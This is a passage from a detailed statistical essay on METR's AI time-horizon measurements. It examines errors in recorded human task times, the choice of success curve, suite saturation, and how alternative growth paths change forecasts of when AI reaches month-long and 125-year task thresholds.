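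The reply holds for software tasks within the tested range. Nguyen and Fithian found that length predicts difficulty well across METR's whole suite, despite the flat stretch. Length might not have predicted it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1, although price seems as sensible a proxy as time. A forecast about software tasks also doesn't require a scale that could compare Shannon with Amundsen.

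Lewis's objection doesn't refute a threshold date either. The date on which AI reaches a 167-hour horizon is the same whether a chart shows hours, their logarithm or any other scale that preserves their order. The scale matters when a forecaster extends a trend as a straight line. A straight line through the logarithms of METR's horizons can continue indefinitely, while one through the share of tasks passed has to stop at 100%. The logarithmic line has fitted the results well so far, but that cannot prove it is the right one to extend.

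The essay's other main argument is that progress on METR's tasks may overstate progress on real problems. METR's tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring, and AI developers can train systems on tasks of that kind, while real problems often lack a known standard of success. Treating human time as a predictive proxy does less to answer this argument. Kwa and colleagues found similar gains on their messier and less messy tasks, but even the messier ones could be scored automatically.

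When METR adds longer tasks, it could test human time as a proxy for difficulty by first using the existing curve to predict how often current AI systems will pass them. If the systems did much better or worse than predicted on tasks of 50 or 100 hours, forecasters would learn, before extending the trend to month-long tasks, that the relationship between human time and difficulty changes at those lengths.

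## Is the spread real difficulty or error in the recorded human times?

Testing longer tasks will help only if METR knows how long those tasks take people. Suppose AI systems keep failing a task with a recorded time of one hour. METR couldn't tell from the failures alone whether the task is unusually hard for AI systems or really takes people four hours, in which case the failures would be expected.

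The forecast depends on whether the spread is real difficulty or timing error. If it is real, month-long projects will also differ in how hard they are for AI, which delays the date at which an AI can pass 80% of them. Errors in the recorded times affect only the test, and METR can reduce them by timing more people. A forecaster who mistakes these errors for real difficulty puts the 80% date too late. Timing errors can also make the estimated 50% horizon too long and the 50% date too early, while a constant real spread does not change that date.

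A threshold defined by planned time is an exception. A company that gives an AI projects scheduled to take a month doesn't know how long its staff would need to finish them, so estimation errors matter in this case too.

### How accurate the recorded times are

In METR's March 2026 review, Alexander Barry measured the errors in the recorded human times. For tasks that several people had completed under timed conditions, he compared each person's time with the geometric mean for that task. He concluded that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true time. Where a researcher had estimated a task's time before anyone completed it under timed conditions, about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

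Errors in the recorded human times have a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings for one timed attempt and 1.5 for an estimate. Averaging two people's times lowers the standard deviation to 0.8 doublings, and averaging four people's lowers it to just under 0.6.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempted each task, but only successful attempts count, so METR rarely has four usable times. They report that METR had to use an expert's estimate instead for 29% of tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, put the number of measured times at "often 0-2" per task. METR also uses some times from quality checks, in which people ran through a task to see whether it worked.

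The longest tasks have the least reliable times, because METR estimated the times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Their recorded times all lie between eight and about 30 hours. This range is less than two doublings, not much wider than the typical error in a single estimate, so the recorded times are a poor guide to which of them takes longest.

Barry assumed that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Korenblit, a data science student who added timing errors to Moss's model, found that extreme times, especially very slow ones, are more common in METR's public data than this assumption implies. A task with only one timed attempt could therefore be off by far more than a factor of three. But when Korenblit raised the assumed error in estimates from about 1.2 doublings to 1.8, the results changed little. Korenblit reported this in an informal forum comment without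 giving figures for the refit, so it is only weak evidence that the exact size of the error doesn't matter.

### How much of the spread the errors can explain

Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so his figure of 2.23 doublings includes errors in the recorded times. If 30% of tasks have estimated times, 40% have two timed attempts each, and 30% are very short with negligible error, which is close to the make-up of METR's suite, Barry's figures give an average error variance of about 0.9. Moss's total variance is 2.23², or 5.0, so errors account for roughly a fifth of it. Removing them leaves a real spread of about 2.0 doublings, a factor of four in human time instead of 4.7.

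If run-to-run noise is one doubling and the doubling time is four months, this correction makes the 80% date about three weeks earlier and the 99% date just under two months earlier. It does not change the 50% date, because the calculation treats the errors only as extra spread.

Errors make up a larger share of the spread among tasks whose human times are estimated. If the real spread is 2.0 doublings for every kind of task, errors account for more than a third of the variance among estimated tasks. Most of the suite's long tasks have estimated times, so a forecaster who measured the spread on long tasks alone and applied it to month-long projects would overstate the real spread more than one who used the whole suite.

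Differences between AI systems also suggest that timing errors are not the main cause of the scatter around METR's success curves. An error in a recorded time makes a task look too hard or too easy for every system. But Kwa and colleagues found that systems share only part of the unexplained difficulty, and much of the rest probably arises because some tasks suit one system better than another.

### Extrapolating back to error-free times

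Barry's larger concern was the 50% horizon of the strongest systems. He tried two ways of estimating what it would be without the errors.

The simpler adjustment was to treat every task recorded as longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, assuming that several tasks really do take that long. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%, which would delay a threshold date by less than a month if horizons double every four months. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, which suggests that they don't result from a few wildly overestimated long tasks. But if METR recorded a two-hour task as six hours, the cap would not correct it.

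His other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), relies on the fact that errors are easy to add even though they are impossible to remove. Barry first multiplied each recorded time by a random factor, using larger errors for estimated tasks and smaller ones for tasks that several people had completed. He made 200 such datasets for each amount of added error and refitted the horizons. He then fitted a curve of the form

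horizon with added error = measured horizon · e^(qλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added error as a multiple of the error variance already in the data, and q is how strongly the horizon responds. At λ = 0 the times are as recorded, and at λ = 1 the error variance doubles. Setting λ to −1 would remove the original error, which no simulation can do directly.

With METR's standard curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a measured 50% horizon of just under 12 hours. METR's review reports a corrected horizon of seven hours and 38 minutes, which is 36% lower. On the fitted curve, adding the same amount of error again to the recorded human times raises the horizon by 56%, and removing the original error divides it by the same factor, 1.56.

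The table shows how the correction changes threshold dates, assuming one doubling every four months. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, which studies how long people live or machines run before failing.

| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon | Shift in 50% date | Corrected 80% horizon | Shift in 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 2.6 months later | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 0.5 months earlier |
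| Standard curve with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 2.7 months later | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 0.6 months earlier |
| One slope shared by all systems | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 0.4 months later | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 0.4 months later |
| Weibull curve | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 2.9 months later | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 0.5 months earlier |
| Local regression | no result | – | 1 h 23 min (+23%) | 1.2 months earlier |

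With the standard curve, errors in the recorded times move the two horizons in opposite directions. Long recorded times tend to be too long, which inflates the 50% horizon of a system near the top of the suite. The 80% horizon depends more on tasks whose recorded times are too short. If a three-hour task is recorded as taking 30 minutes, a system that fails it appears unreliable on short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon. Correcting these errors makes the curve steeper and shortens the wait between the 50% date and the 80% date from about 13 months to about 10.

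The correction hardly changes the shared-slope curve, but that curve's 50% horizon was already much shorter, at about eight hours and 20 minutes. After the correction, the four methods that give a 50% horizon agree to within about an hour. Much of their earlier disagreement about Opus 4.6 may therefore come from timing errors affecting each method differently. Forecasters who use the shared slope, which also predicted unseen tasks better, can mostly ignore the correction.

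The extrapolation is very uncertain. When Barry added as much error as the data already contains, the standard curve's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from zero to 150% (95% range). He could not rule out that the true horizon is up to 60% shorter, which would delay the 50% date by up to 5.3 months. For the 80% horizon, he thought the most likely correction was an increase of about 20%, with anything from zero to 50% possible, so the 80% date could come up to 2.3 months earlier. With local regression, some simulated curves never crossed 50%.

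Timing errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. This fits Kwa's finding that random errors in human time barely affected the original forecast, which used systems with horizons under two hours. But an error that raises only the newest systems' horizons also makes the recent trend too steep, as in the earlier comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5. On a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubles every 3.3 months using the measured horizon for Opus 4.6 and every 4.1 months using the corrected one. Extending the corrected line delays the one-month threshold by five and a half months, about twice the delay from the lower horizon alone, and the 125-year threshold by 13 months. Two models are too few for a forecast, and a trend fitted to many models would change less.

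### Two kinds of error

Whether the 50% horizon needs correcting depends on how the errors in the recorded human times arise. Statisticians distinguish classical error, where recorded times scatter around a task's true time, from Berkson error, where tasks with the same recorded time have true times that scatter around it.

Timing a single contractor per task produces classical measurement error. If a typical skilled person takes four hours on a task, a slow contractor might take eight and a fast one two. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times will have had a slow contractor, so their true times are shorter on average than the recorded ones.

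Berkson error can arise when a researcher gives every task of a certain kind the same estimate. For example, a researcher who knows that building a small web application usually takes eight hours might record eight hours for ten such tasks. Some really take four hours and others take 16, but eight is right on average. Long recorded times are then no more likely to be too long than too short.

An example with numbers shows what follows for the horizon. Suppose recorded task lengths follow a bell curve around 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 4.75 doublings, and every recorded time has an error of 1.5 doublings, as an estimate does. Under classical error, the share of the variance in recorded length that reflects true length is

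b = 1 − 1.5² / 4.75² ≈ 0.9

A task recorded as five doublings above the mean is then, on average, really only 4.5 doublings above it. If its recorded time is eight hours, its true time is about five hours and 40 minutes. By the same arithmetic, a measured 50% horizon of 12 hours is really about eight hours. Under Berkson error, b is 1 and the 12-hour horizon is correct, although the error still flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon.

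SIMEX would give eight hours in both cases. It uses only the recorded times and the AI's results, and these can be identical under the two kinds of error, so adding noise has the same effect on both. Zhao made this point in November 2026. Even under Berkson error, the horizon rises as noise is added, because the added noise is classical. Extrapolating backwards then corrects a bias that didn't exist. The rising curve that Barry found for Opus 4.6 is therefore no evidence that its measured 50% horizon is too long.

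The errors in METR's timed attempts are probably mostly classical, since they come from differences between individuals. The errors in its estimated times could be classical or Berkson. A researcher who estimates a task step by step and misjudges some steps makes classical errors, while one who relies on the usual time for similar tasks makes errors closer to the Berkson type. Because most of the long tasks have estimated times, the correction for Opus 4.6 depends mainly on how researchers made those estimates. For a forecaster using the standard curve, the 2.6-month delay and no delay are both plausible.

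### Results on baselined and estimated tasks

If timing errors matter, results should differ between baselined and estimated tasks, because the estimates have larger errors. Zhao compared the two groups using repeated attempts. For each AI system, he estimated how much shorter tasks have to be for the system to be as likely to pass both of two attempts as it is to pass a single attempt at the original length. If the system always passed or always failed each task, the tasks would not have to be shorter.

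The median distance across systems was 0.78 doublings on baselined tasks and 0.98 on estimated tasks, so tasks had to be shorter by a factor of about 1.7 in the first group and almost 2 in the second. Zhao's mathematics shows that classical error multiplies this distance by 1/b and that Berkson error leaves it unchanged. If the estimates contain more classical error, the distance should therefore be larger on estimated tasks, as it was.

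However, in Zhao's example, classical errors as large as those in METR's estimates stretch the distance by only 10.9%, which is less than the gap of about 26%. Errors would stretch it more in a group of tasks with a narrower range of lengths, so they could still explain the whole gap. But the two groups also contain different kinds of tasks, and Zhao could include only 13 AI systems for the estimated tasks, compared with 20 for the baselined ones. He names measurement error and the mix of tasks as possible explanations and does not choose between them.

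The mix of tasks affects the results. The median distance on all tasks together was 0.66, which is lower than in either group alone and so can't be an average of the two. Zhao's conclusions about how the risk of failure changes within a task held for nine of ten leading systems on the full set but for none on baselined tasks alone, so they also depend on the source of the times. Anyone who analyses METR's data should therefore report results for the two groups separately.

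Comparing the difficulty spread of baselined tasks, which have timed human attempts, with that of estimated tasks would be a more direct test, but METR's suite is too small for it to be decisive. If the real spread is 2.0 doublings, the measured spread should be about 2.2 on tasks with two timed attempts and 2.5 on estimated tasks. The suite has roughly 95 baselined tasks, excluding very short ones, and 65 estimated tasks. Even if all the tasks were independent, the difference between the two measured spreads would have a standard error of almost 0.3, nearly as large as the expected difference.

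### Looking for features that make tasks hard

Another approach is to look for what the unusually hard tasks have in common. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, a wide spread can mean that difficulty is hard to predict or that nobody has yet found the right predictor. If some feature of the tasks predicted part of the leftover difficulty, that part would be real rather than error in the recorded times, and forecasters could ask how common the feature is in month-long projects.

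One analyst working with METR's data tried this in 2026. The analyst gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 access to each task's environment and had it grade the task on about 25 features, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI can easily check its own score, whether known methods are enough to solve the task, whether the work splits into short pieces, and whether the task resembles those that developers use in training. The analyst compared these grades with the gap between actual success rates and the rates METR's curves predict, averaged over four leading models. The analysis left out very short tasks because recent models almost always pass them.

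The features explained very little. Before seeing the full results, the analyst had named three as the most promising, but all three had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the other features chosen in advance, only whether known methods were sufficient reached statistical significance, and it did so barely, on one of three measures. The confidence intervals were wide.

We would expect this result if the leftover difficulty were only timing error, because no feature of the tasks would then predict it. We would also expect it if the grades were poor or if many features each mattered a little. Matzke, Ly and colleagues warn in *Accounting for Measurement Error and the Attenuation of the Correlation* that noisy measurements can make a correlation look much weaker than it is. Here, timing errors alone could not hide a strong relationship. If they make up a third of the leftover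 variance, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as about 0.4. Errors in GPT-5.4's grades would weaken the observed correlation further.

The analyst still believes that AI systems are much better at some kinds of software task than others, and suspects that METR's suite is too uniform to show this clearly. In the original suite, AI systems succeeded less often on tasks that Kwa and colleagues scored as "messier", even after allowing for task length, so at least some of the difficulty that length didn't explain was real.

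### Data that would settle the question

Timing several people on each long task would provide the most useful new data. Five successful attempts at a task would reduce the error in its recorded time from 1.5 doublings to about 0.5. Doing this for the 26 long tasks that have only estimates would take at least 1,000 hours of skilled work, and more once failed attempts are included. If the spread in difficulty then stayed nearly as wide, forecasters would know that it is real and will also be present at the threshold.

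An analyst could use the same data to tell which kind of error the estimates contain, by plotting the measured times against the earlier estimates on logarithmic scales and fitting a line. Under Berkson error the line has a slope of one, because the estimates are right on average at every length. Under classical error the slope is below one, and tasks with the highest estimates turn out shorter than estimated. METR already has both estimates and measured times for some tasks, which Barry used to determine the size of the error, so a first version of this test needs no new data. Timing people on the shorter tasks that have only estimates would add more data at little cost.

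Both tests can use only tasks that someone manages to complete. METR estimated the times for some tasks because everyone who tried them had failed, and those tasks may take much longer than the estimates. Recording a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours would recover some of the missing information, provided the person failed because of the task and didn't give up or run into a technical fault.

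## What happens at high success rates and beyond the longest tasks?

Even with accurate human times, a forecaster would still have to choose the shape of the success curve. The choice makes little difference near the 50% horizon, where an AI's passes and failures are most informative. At a 99% success rate, or on tasks longer than any in the suite, the results provide little information, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape.

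### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

METR's success curve is called log-logistic, because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an AI has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time. The probability of success is then

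p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the AI's 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and that AI systems are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The constant-risk curve has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

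People's results fitted a constant risk of failure much worse. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Ord calculated that constant risk would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis for AI systems too. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

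p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the constant-risk curve. If κ is below 1, the risk appears to fall as a task goes on, so an AI that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated κ at around 0.6 for most AI systems and about 0.37 for people. An extra adjustable number never makes a curve's best fit worse, but Ord was convinced because every AI system's κ was significantly below 1. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than this one.

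The table compares the three curves for an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours. The slope of the log-logistic curve is set to give the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve.

| Success curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | less than one in a trillion |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.15% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 36 minutes | 27 seconds | 6% |

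The last two curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than two, and their success rates on month-long tasks differ by a factor of 40. The difference on month-long tasks affects forecasts of when AI will first complete one. On the log-logistic curve, this AI already completes one in 16 month-long tasks. On the Weibull curve, it would need a 50% horizon of about 16 hours to do as well, which would take another eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

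The gap at 99% was much larger in the fits to METR's data than in the table. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's, a difference of 4.3 doublings, which is enough to delay any 99% threshold date by 17 months at the same pace. The gap may be larger because curves fitted separately don't have to agree at 80%. With κ at 0.6 and equal 50% horizons, a twentyfold gap at 99% would mean that the 80% horizons already differed by almost a factor of two. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but accepts that the data don't favour it and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

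### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks

A κ below 1 can arise even if risk stays constant during each task, as long as it differs between tasks in the right way. Zhao proves that constant risks that vary between tasks can produce METR's curve, as well as every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. Ord had already raised this possibility for κ below 1 in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an AI and half are hard. The AI's half-life is 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its risk of failing stays constant within a task.

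| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |

If all tasks carried the same constant risk of failure, a 45% success rate at four hours would imply 20% at eight hours (0.45 squared). The AI succeeds on 36%, because nearly all the four-hour tasks it passes are easy ones, and it is still fairly likely to pass easy tasks at eight hours. An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that the risk falls as a task goes on.

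Having the AI attempt each task twice distinguishes the two explanations. In the example, it passes both attempts at 36% of four-hour tasks, the same as its success rate on a single attempt at eight-hour tasks. The figures match because, at constant risk, two attempts at a four-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an eight-hour task of the same kind. If instead all four-hour tasks were alike and the risk fell during each one, the AI would pass both attempts at only 20% of them.

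Zhao's measure from the comparison of baselined and estimated tasks is how many times shorter tasks must be for an AI to pass both of two attempts as often as it passes a single attempt at the longer tasks. This measure also tests whether the risk of failure changes during a task. The factor is two if the average risk stays constant, more than two if it falls, and less than two if it rises.

Zhao found no evidence of falling risk in his main analyses of METR's data, because none of the 95% intervals lay entirely above two. For Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was about 1.4, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.9, which points to rising risk. When Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, the upper end of that interval rose just above two. The five leading systems in METR's older data stayed below two in this stricter comparison too. But the newer data gave no clear result when limited to tasks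 with measured human times, so the case for rising risk is weaker than the case against inferring falling risk from the curve.

The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. This can't be confirmed with METR's suite, because it doesn't include any task at two lengths. If longer tasks are also harder per hour, the factor can drop below two even when the risk within each task is constant.

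Experiments that vary the length of the same task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with computer-generated tasks and 10,664 attempts. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was geometric, meaning that the success rate fell by a constant proportion with each added unit of length. In the other eight, it stayed high up to a critical length and then dropped. Neither pattern shows the risk of failure falling as a task goes on, but the only other curve tested was a straight line, so the comparison could have missed a gradual fall. The rate of decline depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model, as it should if the mixture explanation is right. Artificial tasks are a weak guide to month-long projects, but these results are better evidence for constant risks that differ between tasks than for a risk that falls during each task.

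The explanation matters for threshold dates because the mixture of tasks can change. The AI in the example has a 50% horizon of three hours when half the tasks are hard. If only a tenth were hard, its horizon would be almost 14 hours, more than two doublings longer. If the risk instead fell in the same way within every task, the curve would depend only on the AI, and a forecaster could apply it to other work with more confidence.

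### How failures on short tasks lengthen a horizon

A log-logistic curve steep enough to fit an AI's results on long tasks can predict near-certain success on very short ones, but real systems still fail a few of these. Such failures have a large influence because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts about ten times as heavily as one on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. As a result, failures on very short tasks make the whole fitted curve shallower.

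For a strong system, a shallower curve can have a longer 50% horizon. If an AI passes 95% of five-minute tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, the log-logistic curve through those two points falls to 50% at 16.6 hours. If a developer then fixes most of the AI's careless mistakes, so that it passes 99.5% of the five-minute tasks but still 60% of the eight-hour ones, the curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% at 11.7 hours. The 50% horizon drops by half a doubling even though the AI has improved, while the 80% horizon rises from 1.4 hours to 3.2.

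The same thing happened in METR's test that removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes. The change lengthened its 80% horizon but cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. A forecaster using the 50% horizon would therefore put every threshold date almost two months later, even though the change improved the model's results. Results on tasks much longer than the horizon would normally keep the far end of the curve in place, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. The change substantially shortened the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite.

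The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 also made curves shallower. The fitting procedure included a penalty proportional to β², which discouraged steep curves. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a common way to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one was strong enough to distort the results. METR made the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, which shortened recent 50% horizons and generally lengthened 80% horizons, especially those of earlier models.

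### The range of results for Claude Opus 4.6

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable in its March 2026 review, compared with the factor of two already reported for its 80% horizon. If horizons double every four months, those ranges shift the threshold dates by just over two months at 50% success and four months at 80%.

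The 99% horizon varies far more. METR doesn't publish one, but its 50% and 80% horizons determine the rest of each curve in the table below.

| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Standard curve with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 hours | 77 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 11 hours | 68 minutes | 8 seconds |
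| One slope shared by all systems | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |

The 99% horizons from the Weibull and standard curves differ by a factor of 2.4, much less than the factor of 20 that Ord reported. Sharing one slope between systems makes a bigger difference, giving a 99% horizon 16 times as long as the Weibull curve's. This approach predicted unseen tasks best in METR's tests, but those tests mostly measure how well a curve predicts ordinary success rates, so they provide little evidence of its accuracy at 99%.

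Extending each curve from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at four months per doubling, puts 50% success on tasks of one working month between May and July 2027, and 99% success between March 2030 and July 2031. All these forecasts use the same test results and the same doubling time.

Most of the implied 99% horizons are also as short as the suite's single-step tasks, which take people only seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the first version of GPT-4 passed 98% of these tasks but only 23% of the longer ones in the main collection, and they noted a jump in success rates between the two groups. A single smooth curve fitted to both groups may therefore misestimate success rates in each. Even if the curve were accurate, near-perfect results on ten-second questions would be poor evidence of how reliably an AI can carry out a project.

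Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require many more tasks. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa estimates about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. With fewer tasks, a perfect score would be weak evidence that an AI succeeds at least 99% of the time, since an AI that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing even 300 independent tasks. If the 99% horizon grows at about the same pace as horizons at other success rates, as METR expects, the uncertainty about the curve affects the level of the 99% trend much more than its slope.

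Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, more than most choices of curve do. It also somewhat lowers the 80% horizons of most recent models.

Together, excluding the public tasks and using one slope for all systems reduce the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about five hours and 45 minutes, less than half the standard figure. A forecaster who made both choices would put every 50% threshold date about four months later.

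### The upper end of the suite

METR has repeatedly had to measure leading systems with only a few tasks near their horizons, such as the 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite. The enlarged suite soon had the same problem, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could pass most of it.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those with better task coverage. METR gives no precise estimates for models above the limit.

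A horizon in this range can depend heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose an AI passes four of five tasks that each take about 20 hours, so its 80% horizon is 20 hours. Its 50% horizon is then longer than any task in the suite and has to be extrapolated. With the slope of the standard curve for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 200 hours, already past the one-month threshold of 167 hours. With the slope shared by all systems, it is about 105 hours, and the threshold is almost three months away.

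If the AI fails one more of the five tasks, its success rate at 20 hours drops to 60%. The 50% horizon falls sharply on both the steeper and shallower curves, and on the standard one it drops from about 200 hours to about 40. That one task moves the forecast date by more than nine months. In a fit to the whole suite, results on shorter tasks would reduce this change, but their effect would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

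New tasks would solve the problem, but long ones take people many hours to attempt. The human attempts behind METR's original suite took 2,529 hours. Having three people attempt each of five month-long tasks would take about as long, and some of the attempts would probably fail. Kwa and colleagues add that realistic long tasks often have success criteria too complex for automatic scoring, so people would also have to grade the AI's work.

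A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests cheaper alternatives, such as training an AI to judge how long tasks would take people, or observing how AI systems perform in real use. Many of these would not measure ability in human hours. The commenter thinks METR may be able to tell next year whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether its time horizon exceeds about 200 hours. One working month is just under 200 hours, while 125 years is more than a thousand times as long.

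## How much does the spread matter beside the growth path?

Almost every date so far assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed pace. If the pace changes before the horizon reaches 125 years, the forecast could be wrong by years, however well the forecaster knows the difficulty spread. Moss examined this by fitting several growth paths to the same test results. The AI Futures model allows for a changing pace with a single number for how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

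### Four paths through the same results

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves for the growth of ability over time. On the linear path, ability rises at a constant rate, so the horizon grows exponentially. On the quadratic path, the rise speeds up, so each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The power-law path can speed up or slow down, and the data favoured speeding up. The saturating path is an S-shaped curve that levels off.

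Moss scored the four growth paths on how well each predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and all four paths predicted success rates with about the same accuracy. He concluded that one cannot tell exponential from faster growth with the data, so forecasters have to choose based on their prior beliefs.

This score is a weaker test of the growth paths than it seems. Moss's model lets each AI be stronger or weaker than the path predicts. If the score leaves out one result at a time, the model can still estimate an AI's ability from its other results, so quite different paths could score about equally well. A harder test would be to leave out all results from the newest systems and see which path best predicts their horizons.

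The paths lead to very different dates. The table shows Moss's average date for each except the saturating path, which almost never reaches either threshold.

| Threshold | Growth path | 50% success | 80% success, typical | 80% success, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Linear | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| One working month | Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
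| One working month | Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 125 years | Linear | July 2032 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| 125 years | Quadratic | December 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| 125 years | Power law | June 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

At 50% success, switching from the linear to the quadratic path brings the date for the one-month threshold forward by 10 months and the date for the 125-year threshold forward by 31 months. The 95% interval for the 125-year threshold runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on the linear path and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic path. They overlap by only nine months. Each interval assumes that its path is correct. Moss warns that the intervals are also too narrow because he treated the recorded human times as exact.

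Switching from typical to marginal horizons moves the forecast less than changing the growth path does. Moss considers a forecaster who requires 80% success at 125 years and gives equal weight to the quadratic and power-law paths. The switch moves that forecaster's date from June 2030 to April 2031, or about 0.9 years. On the linear path, the shift is about 1.7 years. The same gap in doublings adds less time on an accelerating path because the AI gets through the last few doublings faster.

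Even these figures overstate the effect of the spread, because Moss's marginal horizons are too short for his own estimate of the spread. Correcting the gap to about one doubling would make the shift four or five months on the linear path and two or three months on the accelerating paths. For the 125-year threshold, the choice of path therefore matters several times as much as the spread.

The starting level also makes a large difference to the one-month date. METR's trend since 2023 has the same doubling time as Moss's linear path, but extending it from Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon gave September 2027, a year before Moss's date. Much of the gap is probably because Moss's path follows the average ability of the systems in his data, while the other calculation starts from one of the strongest.

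### What the older results add

Moss's first analysis used only METR's newer data. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would narrow the choice of growth path. He guessed that the linear path and a power law that speeds up slightly would fit the whole period best.

A quadratic curve that rises ever faster after 2024 must be flatter before then. If it bends sharply enough, it implies that ability hardly improved, or even fell, in the earliest years. But horizons grew about 200-fold between GPT-2 and the release of GPT-4 in early 2023.

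Moss then refitted the paths to all the available data, and their scores came even closer together, within about three points. But with the older models included, all the paths had trouble fitting the data, because progress sped up fairly abruptly around 2024 and a single smooth curve has trouble following such a change. Moss preferred the newer data for this reason, and doubted that very old results help much with forecasting.

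A line with one change of slope might fit better than any of the four. Moss considered one that changes slope around the release of OpenAI's o1 but did not fit it, because the computation takes a long time. If this line fit best, forecasters would have less reason to expect further acceleration, since a single jump from one steady pace to another can look like a smooth upward curve. The 125-year date would then be closer to the linear path's date than to the quadratic path's, provided the newer pace lasts.

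### How the AI Futures model uses a horizon

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends the horizon over effective compute rather than directly over calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with software improvements that achieve more with the same power. Each forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires, then simulates when a leading company will have it.

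The conversion from horizon to effective compute depends on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. If it is 1, every doubling of the horizon is equally hard. If it is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and if it is above 1, each is harder.

Suppose for simplicity that effective compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. Let the next doubling of the horizon take D months and each later one take d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

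months = D·(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

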